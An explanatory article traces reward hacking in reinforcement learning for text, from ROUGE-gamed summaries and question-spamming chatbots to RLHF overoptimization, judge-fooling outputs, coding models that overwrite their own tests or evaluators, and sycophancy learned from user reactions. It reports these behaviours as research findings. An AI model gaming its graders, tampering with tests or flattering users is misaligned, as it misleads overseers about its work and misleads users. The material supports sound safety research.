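# Safety problems noted in early reinforcement learning for language and later rediscovered

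## How text generators were trained with rewards before 2020

Reinforcement learning (RL) for language trains a program to write by scoring the text it produces and making high-scoring outputs more likely. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attributes ChatGPT's success to one form of RL. Before ChatGPT, between about 2015 and 2020, researchers applied RL to small neural networks that wrote dialogue, headlines, translations, captions and melodies. They ran into faults that others met again in the 2020s in far larger models, often under new names.

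### Writing one token at a time

These text generators produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from left to right. At each step, a neural network takes the input (such as a German sentence, a news article or a question) and the text so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it and repeats until the text is complete. In RL terms, the network is a policy and each choice of a token is an action. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, put a typical vocabulary at 10,000 words or more and a typical sentence at 10 to 30 words, which gives at least 10^40 possible outputs for a ten-word sentence.

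Training starts with imitation of a large body of human text. At every position, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make the word the human wrote a little more probable. The result is the pretrained model. During this stage, the network only continues sentences that people wrote. When it later generates text by itself, it has to continue its own sentences, and one odd word puts it in a situation that training never covered, so errors accumulate. Ranzato and colleagues named this mismatch exposure bias, and it was one of their reasons for turning to RL, where the network trains on its own output.

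They also objected that imitation improves the probability of the next word, while researchers judged translations and summaries by metrics computed on the finished text. For translation the usual metric was BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002) introduced in *Bleu*. It measures what fraction of the machine's words, word pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in a human reference translation, and averages the four fractions. A very short output could do well on these fractions by containing only safe words, so BLEU lowers the score of translations that are too short. Papineni (2002) wrote in an abstract that this brevity penalty "prevents cheating".

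Lin (2004) proposed ROUGE, a similar set of measures for summaries, which count the units that a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. ROUGE-2 is the share of the reference's adjacent word pairs that the machine's text also contains. One reference headline in Ranzato and colleagues' data, "rebel leader to move to ceasefire area", contains six such pairs. One of their networks wrote "ugandan rebel leader to join ceasefire talks", which recovers two of the six. The scrambled line "to ceasefire area rebel leader to move" would recover five. Word overlap tracks quality fairly well among texts that someone wrote in good faith, but much less well among all the strings a network could produce. BLEU and ROUGE are proxy rewards, scores that stand in for what the designers want.

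Ordinary neural-network training cannot use such a score directly because it needs a gradient, the slope that shows how a tiny change in each parameter would change the result. A tiny change in a parameter usually leaves the chosen words, and therefore the BLEU score, unchanged. The score jumps only when a word changes to a different word, so there is no slope for training to follow.

### The REINFORCE update

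The way round this obstacle dates from long before neural translation. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of learning rules called REINFORCE, which need the slope of the output's probability and never the slope of the reward. For a text y written in response to an input x, the rule is

Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log p(y | x)

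Here θ is the network's parameters, Δθ is the change to them, α is a small step size, r is the reward for the finished text, and b is a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward the network normally gets. The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the text y more probable.

Suppose a network is writing a headline. At the third position it gives the word "police" a probability of 60 percent, and the program picks that word. The finished headline gets a ROUGE score of 0.30, which is 0.10 above the network's average on such articles, so the update makes every word choice in the headline somewhat more likely. In the form that Ranzato and colleagues used, the change to the chosen word's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is the reward difference times one minus the word's probability. Here that is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, before scaling by the step size, and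 the logits of the competing words fall by the same total. If the headline had scored 0.10, the update would have made the same choices less likely by as much. Because the whole headline gets a single reward, each update moves good and bad word choices in the same direction, and it takes many samples to separate them.

Williams proved that the average of these steps points in a direction that increases expected reward. The theorem holds for any reward, which is why the method suited BLEU and ROUGE so well, but it does not show whether a higher reward means better text.

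### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy is one of two quantities that describe what such training does to a policy. It measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so a policy with low entropy produces predictable output. Its formula is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. If a network can answer only "yes" or "no" and gives each answer a probability of 0.5, its entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. At probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls to about 0.47 bits, and a network that always answers "yes" has an entropy of zero.

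Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log₂(p/q), measures how far a distribution p is from another distribution q. If the pretrained model assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 to two outputs, and the policy after RL assigns 0.9 and 0.1, the policy's divergence from the pretrained model is about 0.53 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.74 bits, because KL divergence is not symmetric. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it grows without limit as the policy puts weight on outputs to which the pretrained model assigned almost no probability.

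### From telephone menus to free text

Researchers applied RL to dialogue before neural networks wrote the sentences. In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) described NJFun, a telephone service they built to help callers find things to do in New Jersey. People had written every prompt in advance, but the designers could not agree on when to ask an open question ("How may I help you?") instead of a narrow one, or when to confirm the speech recognizer's output with the caller. They identified 42 situations with two sensible actions in each, which makes 2^42 possible policies. In the training phase, 54 AT&T employees held 311 conversations with a version that chose between these actions at random. The researchers then used the logs to calculate the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward was +1 if the system queried its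 database for exactly the right activity, place and time of day, and −1 otherwise.

With 21 new callers, task completion rose from 52 to 64 percent, just short of conventional statistical significance. The callers' opinions did not change significantly on any of five questions. So as early as 2002, an RL system showed a gain on the rewarded measure without its users reporting a better experience. The system could do little damage because Singh and colleagues had taken care that any sequence of its choices would make sense to a caller, which is not guaranteed when a policy picks among 10,000 words at every step.

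Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge when they started from a random network. Their algorithm, MIXER, starts from a model already trained to imitate human text. At first, it continues this training on most of each sentence and uses REINFORCE only for the last two or three words. It then gradually extends REINFORCE towards the start until it covers the whole sentence. MIXER raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 on headlines, and BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 on image captions.

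In the same paper, Ranzato and colleagues also scored their headline networks on the metric they had not been trained on. The network with ROUGE as its reward reached a BLEU score of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for the network that had only imitated people and 9.32 for one with BLEU as its reward. Training for one measure of word overlap had therefore lowered the score on another. They concluded that one should train on the metric used for testing. The results also suggest that part of the gain came from fitting the metric rather than from better headlines, but the experiment had no human judges and could not settle this.

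Conversation has no reference text to count overlaps with, so Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wrote a reward by hand. Their starting point was a chatbot that had learned from film subtitles and answered far too many remarks with "I don't know". They let two copies talk to each other and rewarded every turn on three counts:

- Ease of answering: the reward fell if a turn made one of eight dull replies likely to follow.
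- Information flow: it fell if a turn resembled the same speaker's previous one.
- Coherence: it rose if the turn and the preceding conversation were good predictors of each other. This part carried half the total weight, and Li and colleagues added it to avoid replies that were "highly rewarded but are ungrammatical or not coherent".

Simulated conversations averaged 2.68 turns under pure imitation and 4.48 with RL. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because a conversation counted as over when one of eight dull phrases appeared, and the reward penalized turns likely to prompt those phrases. The human judgments are better evidence. Judges shown five-turn conversations preferred the RL system to a strong earlier one in 72 percent of cases and the earlier one in 12 percent. For single replies, they preferred the RL system in 40 percent of cases and the earlier one in 36 percent.

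The penalty for repetition compared only neighbouring turns of the same speaker, so it missed longer loops, and the two copies of the system sometimes asked each other's name and age over and over. The fundamental problem, Li and colleagues wrote, was that a hand-written reward "can't possibly cover the crucial aspects that define an ideal conversation". They would have preferred real rewards from people.

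The approach spread quickly. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) cites many systems for translation, general text generation and image captioning that used REINFORCE alone or as one stage of training. Some replaced the word-overlap score with a second network that learned to tell machine text from human text, so the reward was also learned. The survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also lists experiments with melodies and molecules. The reward for the melody generator, Sequence Tutor, included a penalty for moving away from its pretrained model.

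These researchers wanted to generate better text. They wrote about exposure bias, dull replies and test scores, and when a reward had unintended results, they treated it as a flaw in the reward or the training method. Few of them described their work as safety research.

### Reward hacking in the safety literature

AI safety researchers were writing about the same mechanism in the same years, mostly with robots and games in mind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) appeared in June 2016, the same month as Li and colleagues' dialogue paper. It used the term reward hacking for cases where an objective has an easy solution that "formally maximizes it but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In its running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes. Another version is rewarded for using more cleaning supplies, which is normally a fair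 measure of work, and it pours bleach down the drain. The paper connected reward hacking to Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

Amodei and colleagues suggested combining several rewards, which might be harder to game than one. Li and colleagues had just done this with their coherence term, for much the same reason, though they didn't describe it in those terms. Amodei and colleagues worried little about language. They thought that systems that only output a recommendation to people, "such as speech systems", had relatively limited potential for harm, and that in the simple systems of the day such faults might not arise or would be easy to correct.

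A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, supplied what Li and colleagues had wished for, though for Atari games and simulated robots. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that predict these choices. If two clips have equal total scores, the model predicts an even split; if one is a point ahead, it predicts that people will choose that clip about 73 percent of the time. The policy is then trained to earn high scores from the reward model. With 900 comparisons, gathered in less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do backflips, which nobody had a formula for scoring.

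Christiano and colleagues described a policy "exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function" and produced an example in Pong. When they collected all comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the game. New comparisons during training reduced the problem because they covered situations that the changing policy had begun to reach.

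Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) moved from control problems to language models from 2019 onwards (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*). By then, researchers training text generators with rewards had run into four problems. In reward exploitation, a policy raises its proxy reward in ways that do not serve what the reward stands for. For example, people found the highest-scoring version of one summarizer the hardest to read. When the reward comes from a person's reactions, a policy can learn flattery, now usually called sycophancy, which means telling people what they like to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In diversity collapse, a model's outputs narrow to a few forms. In language drift, a model loses the grammar and meanings of human language while its task score keeps rising.

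## Reward exploitation, or high scores for bad text

Reward exploitation, which most researchers now call reward hacking, can leave a text's quality unchanged or make it much worse. A news summarizer from 2017 is a clear early example, and coding models that overwrite their own tests are among the most recent.

### What counts as exploitation

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, which measures what the designers care about. The paper proves that hardly any useful proxy meets this condition when a policy can be any probability distribution over actions, as it can be for a text generator. The condition is therefore too strict to separate good rewards from bad ones.

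Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a more practical test, which compares the trained policy with a base policy such as the pretrained model. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward on the base policy's own outputs, and the policy that maximizes the proxy has to earn less true reward than the base policy:

J(π*, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here R is the true reward, π* is the policy that maximizes the proxy, and J is the average reward a policy earns. The correlation requirement excludes proxies that never tracked the true reward, and the comparison excludes policies that turn out mediocre but no worse than before. Researchers often use the term more loosely to include tricks that raise the score without changing quality.

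A coding bug is a different problem from reward exploitation, which can happen even when the program computes exactly what its designers intended. If a programmer types a minus sign by mistake and training pushes a summarizer towards the lowest possible ROUGE score, the summaries get worse, but that reward never tracked quality. A bug can also give a policy something to exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a checker for maths answers that accepts a result off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. This becomes reward exploitation if a policy learns to use the error to get higher rewards.

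An overfitted model scores well on its training examples and worse on new ones. A policy that exploits its reward can keep its high score on new examples, because the flaw is in the reward rather than the training sample. However, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) point out that overfitting is also a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a limited set of examples.

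A metric can also be merely noisy. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality X plus an independent random error Z, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that a text whose proxy score is one point above average is then better than average by

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

points, where Var is the variance. If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in the score is real. More noise makes the real share smaller but never negative, so noise of this kind cannot explain a policy whose score rises while its quality falls. Either the errors follow some pattern that the policy has learned to produce, or their distribution is much less well behaved than this.

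### A summarizer trained on ROUGE-L

*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, Salesforce Research, 2017) trained a network to summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The dataset had 287,113 articles with human-written summaries for training and 11,490 for testing. The network first learned to imitate the human summaries and then trained with RL. The reward was ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the network's summary and the human one, with gaps allowed. The baseline in the REINFORCE rule was the score of the summary the network wrote when it always chose its most probable word.

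Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk also judged the summaries for 100 random test articles. They saw each article beside its human and machine summaries, without knowing which summary was which. Five workers rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
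| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Imitation, then RL | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Imitation, then RL and imitation mixed | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

RL raised ROUGE-L by 3.59 points on articles outside the training data, so overfitting does not explain the result. But readability fell by 2.58 points on a 10-point scale. Relevance fell much less, as one would expect when the reward depends on using the right words but not on whether they form sentences.

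One of the articles reports that the Formula One driver Jenson Button could not start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The network trained with RL alone began its summary with a good sentence copied almost word for word from the article. The rest was mostly fragments: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." It ended with the words "In" and "And", each followed by a full stop. This summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, which counts single words. The imitation-only network's summary used mostly complete sentences and scored 41.58.

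The score is high because the output shares many words with the human summary, which mentions Button and the Bahrain Grand Prix and says that Lewis Hamilton has out-qualified and finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at every race. All seven words of "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain" occur in the human summary, although they come from two different sentences. So do the words of "Button has out-qualified", and ROUGE-1 gives them full credit even though they attribute Hamilton's results to Button, who never left the garage. The stray "And" also matches the only "and" in the human summary.

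A little arithmetic shows why such fragments pay. The version of ROUGE-1 that Paulus and colleagues reported is

F = 2m / (c + r)

where m is the number of matching words, c is the length of the machine's summary and r is the length of the human one. Suppose the network adds one more word, which has a probability q of matching. The expected score rises whenever q is greater than F/2. At a score of 0.50, any word with more than a one-in-four chance of a match is worth adding, and common words such as "in" and "the" often have that chance. The formula for ROUGE-L has the same form, with m as the length of the shared series of words. Neither formula subtracts anything for a sentence that stops after "has".

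Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2, which counts matching word pairs, as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

They had warned earlier in the paper that a network could raise its score on such metrics without writing better summaries. To prevent this, they trained on a weighted sum of the RL objective and the original imitation objective, which penalized the network for making human-like word sequences less probable. With this mixture, readability rose to 7.04, slightly above the imitation-only network's score. The summaries kept only 1.41 of the 3.59 points that RL had added to ROUGE-L, which suggests that much of the original gain had come from text that was hard to read. The mixture did less for accuracy. Its summary of the Button article is grammatical but includes the claim that "Button was his team mate in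 the 11 races in Bahrain".

Other policies of the period got high scores in equally simple ways. A chatbot asked a question in every turn, and a molecule generator repeated a single letter.

### A BLEU gain that raters did not confirm

Google had encountered a milder version of the problem a year earlier. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, trained translation networks by imitation and then refined them with RL. Because BLEU works poorly on single sentences, they used a similar score called GLEU as the reward. GLEU compares runs of one to four tokens and takes the smaller of two fractions: the share of the machine's runs that occur in the human translation, and the share of the human translation's runs that occur in the machine's. They also kept some of the imitation objective during RL, as Paulus and colleagues did later.

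For English to French, RL raised the BLEU score of a group of eight networks from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences on a scale from 0 for nonsense to 6 for perfect. The average rating was 4.46 before RL and 4.44 after, while human translations averaged 4.82.

The raters did not confirm the gain. Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons: 500 sentences may have been too few, an improvement of 0.81 BLEU points may be too small for people to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The data also don't show any real damage, so this is much weaker evidence of exploitation than the summarizer's fall in readability. Wu and colleagues still left RL out of their experiments on Google's far larger production data, because the result "cast doubt on whether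 RL improves the real translation quality".

For English to German, the result looked more like ordinary overfitting. RL raised the BLEU score by about 0.4 points on the development sentences, which the researchers used to decide when to stop training, but lowered it from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test sentences.

### Rewards learned from people

A reward model trained on human judgments might be less crude than word overlap. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested this at OpenAI with Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries and used them for RLHF.

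This worked well in moderation. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an imitation-only model ten times as large. The researchers then trained a series of policies to optimize an earlier reward model's score more and more strongly. People liked the summaries better at first, but further optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

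The text at the far end of this range is about as bad as the Button summary. One person had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The overoptimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended with abuse and "pls". Many of the others ended with "pls halp". A separate test suggests that these pleas came from a reward model's bias toward requests for advice. Stiennon and colleagues added the question "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not ask for advice. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the version with the question higher in about two thirds of cases. The overoptimized policy had trained against a reward model of the same size.

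Stiennon and colleagues cited Paulus and colleagues for the same effect with ROUGE, and compared ROUGE directly with a learned reward model. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling. Quality eventually declined with either score, but it peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE. ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. Its rankings matched human judgments in about 57 percent of comparisons between summaries from the imitation-only models, but in only about 50 percent, no better than chance, for summaries from the model trained on human feedback.

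### The overoptimization curve

Drawing the whole curve accurately would have required an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained policies against the proxies and used the gold model to measure how quality changed.

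In their results, the gold score depends on d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For RL and for best-of-n sampling, the formulas are

R_RL(d) = d (α − β log d)

R_bon(d) = d (α − β d)

Both scores start at zero. The coefficient α describes how quickly optimization improves the text, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. The RL formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.4, quality would peak at a KL divergence of about 20 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), with a gain of about 1.8. At about 148 nats the gain would be gone, and further training would make the model worse than before RL, although the proxy score would have risen throughout and would continue to rise.

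Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on samples of up to 1,000 texts, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so at these sizes a more capable policy did not exploit the reward any faster.

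They attribute the downturn to the policy producing text unlike the text the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the human comparisons, the reward model may learn that length is good, and training can then push the policy towards answers far longer than anyone wants. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give the same explanation in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and try to repair the reward model during training by giving more weight to old comparisons that resemble the policy's current output.

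Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for the RL curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality. This makes it hard to attribute the problem to a separate reward model or to the RL algorithm.

Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) gave one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Once K exceeds log M, more optimization brings no further benefit and risks harm. Because of the logarithm, a team that wants to double the useful KL divergence has to square the number of comparisons,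 for example from a thousand to a million. The rule closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, although these again used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people.

### Programs as graders

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks a final answer against an answer key or runs the policy's code against tests. Researchers widely assumed that such rewards would be hard to game. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026 on what happens when the checker makes mistakes. They concluded that the number of mistakes matters less than whether the policy can learn to cause them.

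Random errors in rewards can do much less damage than a consistent flaw that a model can exploit. Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a random 40 percent of a model's training questions. The model still reached 72 percent on a standard maths test, compared with 76 percent under correct rewards. Random rewards have even raised some models' scores. Egashira and colleagues (2026) added one flaw to a checker for arithmetic problems, so that it accepted wrong answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage, because the trick earned too little reward.

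Gupta and Joshi report that the damage in this experiment depended on how much the trick improved the reward and how often the policy happened to produce it before training. This is expected, because an RL update can only reinforce text that the policy has already sampled. The same applies to the ROUGE summarizer. A network with a wide vocabulary will occasionally write a broken sentence full of the right words, and each time such a sentence scores above the baseline, similar ones become more likely.

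Many graders in RLVR are language models, and some of their flaws are easy to trigger. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that a judge would approve responses that contained only a phrase that normally opens a chain of reasoning. When they trained a policy against such a judge, 94 percent of its outputs became "Thought Process:" with no answer. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu (2026), five of ten training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

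Deterministic programs have loopholes too. Helff and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles that required working out a general rule from examples. The checker tested only whether the model's rule put the right label on each example, so models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one instead of finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74 percent of the hard puzzles. The checker worked as written, but, like ROUGE, it measured something easier to achieve than what its designers wanted.

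### Policies that change the grader

The policies in these examples exploit a grader by writing text that it scores too highly. In 2022, Gao and colleagues mentioned that a policy might also actively manipulate its proxy. They left this out of their analysis because models then were not powerful enough to do it, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were.

Khalifa and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi include, built a coding task in which a model could overwrite the program that tested its solutions. Two of eight models learned to do so through RL alone. The researchers then trained six models to imitate worked solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained such cheating, before applying RL. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of RL, and their real performance collapsed.

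Wu and Tang (2026) tracked the process in a similar setting. Early attempts to tamper with the evaluator failed, and the policy returned to ordinary solutions. Later attempts succeeded, most readily when honest solutions earned little reward. Gao and colleagues' smooth curve does not show this kind of retreat and return. At the end, the model Phi-4-mini was overwriting the evaluator in 99.9 percent of its attempts and solving 1.2 percent of the programming problems.

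As in 2017, training pushes a proxy too far, but the model may now be able to change how it is scored. The Salesforce summarizer could only choose words, which couldn't alter the program that calculated ROUGE. A coding model writes programs, and these may run on the same computer as the tests. RL can reinforce an exploit only after the model has written working code that defeats the check, so better models are likelier to find one. Mixing in an imitation objective repaired the broken summaries, but it is a less obvious remedy here because code that tampers with a test can look fluent.

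These experiments provide little evidence of how often tampering happens when the largest companies train their models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used models from the Qwen family, few used models with more than 32 billion parameters, and most used mathematical tasks. For frontier models, the review includes only measurements of finished systems. Thaman (2026) tested 13 of them on tasks that required tools and found that they exploited the grading scripts in 0 to 22.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. Closing the loopholes in the scripts cut the rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

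## Learning to please the person who gives the reward

A text generator's reward can also come from its readers' reactions, such as laughing, sending a friendly reply, pressing a thumbs-up button or continuing to chat. Training then reinforces whatever text tends to get these reactions. Useful answers often get them, but compliments and agreement with false claims can too.

Unlike the ROUGE summarizer, which could raise its score without affecting anyone, a policy that learns from reactions has to affect a person. The user's laughter or approval is genuine, but people can like a reply that is wrong or bad for them.

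Pleasing people is usually harmless. Someone who asks for a bread recipe will be pleased to get a good one. But suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan that contains a serious arithmetic error. A policy that serves the user's interests points out the error, while a sycophantic one praises the plan. If the plan were sound, both policies would praise it, and their replies would not show which one was sycophantic.

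### Cobot and its keenest trainers

Software was learning from users' rewards before neural text generation. *Cobot* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2001) describes a software agent of the same name in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world where people chatted in shared rooms. Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as staying silent, quoting the *Boston Globe*, introducing two users to each other or starting a "roll call", a local word game in which people declared their agreement with a phrase. Users could type commands to reward or punish it. Commands they already used on one another, such as "hug" and "spank", counted as weaker signals. Over five months in 2000, the researchers logged 3,171 instances of feedback from 254 users.

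Cobot learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. Most people gave so little feedback that their policies stayed close to random. But one user, who clearly preferred roll calls, gave feedback 594 times, and the policy for this user chose roll calls with probability 0.99. Cobot's behaviour shifted strongly towards roll calls whenever this user was present. Isbell and colleagues wrote that Cobot did its best to "please" such trainers when they arrived and returned to a more even mix of actions when they left.

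They reported no flattery, and Cobot had little opportunity for it. The closest of its nine actions to a compliment was a remark such as "Everyone here is friendly", based on statistics of recent activity in the room. It could learn which action a person liked but not how to word one more pleasingly. In a longer account, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) mention that some users complained about the extra clutter in the conversation.

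Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, even though Cobot was learning what its trainers wanted. Isbell and colleagues suggested that people grew bored with things they had enjoyed at first, and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback. They concluded that average reward was an inadequate, and perhaps inappropriate, measure of success with human users. They had expected a few enthusiasts to supply much of the feedback, which is partly why they gave each user a separate policy.

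### A chatbot that learned from its users' moods

Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, replaced the nine actions with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. They trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, put them online and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply over several months. They then used RL to train new bots on these logs, without letting the new bots talk to anyone during training. They did this partly for safety, so that they could test a bot before the public used it. They cited a Microsoft chatbot that had started praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release.

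Asking people to rate every reply would not scale, they argued, so they calculated most of the reward from what users typed anyway. It had seven parts, with weights between 0.12 and 0.16:

- Sentiment: a network that had learned from Twitter posts to predict emojis judged how positive the user's message was.
- Change of mood: the reward was higher if the user's most positive moment came later than the most negative one.
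- Laughter: the program counted how often the user typed "ha".
- Words typed: longer messages from the user earned more.
- Conversation length: so did conversations with more turns.
- Similarity: the bot's reply earned more if it was close in meaning to the user's message.
- Questions: a question word such as "how" earned the bot half a point, and a question mark another half.

The bot could earn points for asking questions without any reaction from the user, and Jaques and colleagues described this part of the reward as easy to exploit. The bot they trained without a KL penalty exploited it by asking a question in every turn. It also always used the maximum of 30 tokens, with phrases such as "where did you say to me?" and "you want to talk to you about you". This is the kind of exploitation seen with ROUGE, since the bot could collect the question points even if nobody enjoyed the conversation.

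The learning algorithm probably contributed to the long replies. In Q-learning, a network estimates how much future reward each possible next word will bring, and the policy favours the word with the highest estimate. When the network learns only from old logs, nothing corrects an estimate that is far too high for an untried phrase, and choosing the highest estimate favours these errors. None of the seven rewards was for writing long replies, so inflated estimates may explain the 30-token length better than the reward does.

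When a KL penalty discouraged the bot from moving away from its pretrained model, its language stayed plausible but its tone changed. When a user asked "hey, what's up?", one bot's reply included the words "i'm glad to see you, and i'm so happy that you're not alone". The user answered, "oh thanks, that's very nice of you!" The sentiment reward was designed to detect answers like this.

Jaques and colleagues noticed that every bot trained on human reactions had become more cheerful and supportive. They then listed polite, supportive and cheerful phrases and counted them to measure the change. The bot rewarded only for laughter became the most supportive and cheerful, although its reward measured neither quality. The researchers presumed that such language had led to positive reactions in the logs.

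*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes how a trait can spread when the reward does not target it. The paper tracks such traits with the Price equation, which George Price introduced to describe changes in gene frequency. If selection is the only cause of change, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z is the trait, z̄ is its average, w is the weight selection gives to an output, w̄ is the average weight, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with the trait tend to get more weight. Suppose 10 percent of a bot's replies contain the word "glad" and training gives these replies 1.5 times the weight of the others. Their share grows to 0.15/1.05, or about 14 percent, in one round. The growth is the same whether "glad" made users laugh or merely occurred in the same replies as something funny.

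### More reward without better conversations

Jaques and colleagues recruited 90 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who chatted with the bots for at least three turns each and provided 718 ratings. The workers scored each bot from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so the highest possible total was 35. The paper reports a total of 11.91 for the bot without a KL penalty and 14.67, an average of less than 3 out of 7, for the best-rated bot with one. The five scores for the bot without the penalty add up to 10.92, so the gap may have been larger.

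A footnote gives a more telling comparison with the pretrained model, in which RL improved users' reactions but not the quality ratings. The researchers suspected that their rewards did not fully cover what makes a good conversation. They also noted that the bot with the highest reward was not the best rated, but they based this on the ten best conversations with each type of bot. Over all conversations, the same bot had the highest reward and the best ratings.

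A larger experiment made the gap much clearer. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) trained bots on 45,179 pairs of messages, after removing profanity and other unsuitable input so that the bots would not learn it. Eighty new workers talked to each bot for at least six turns and gave 600 ratings. The reaction scores below are in standard deviations from the average. Ψ-learning is a variant of Q-learning less prone to inflated estimates.

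| Bot | Quality | Diversity | Total of five ratings | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 2.65 | 4.05 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| RL without KL penalty | 1.30 | 1.15 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.23 | 2.65 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Ψ-learning with KL penalty | 1.98 | 2.30 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The bot that drew the most positive reactions had a total rating almost five points below the pretrained model's, well outside the margins of error. The biggest loss was in diversity. Jaques and colleagues suggested that the bots had narrowed their output to a few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in a limited set of logs.

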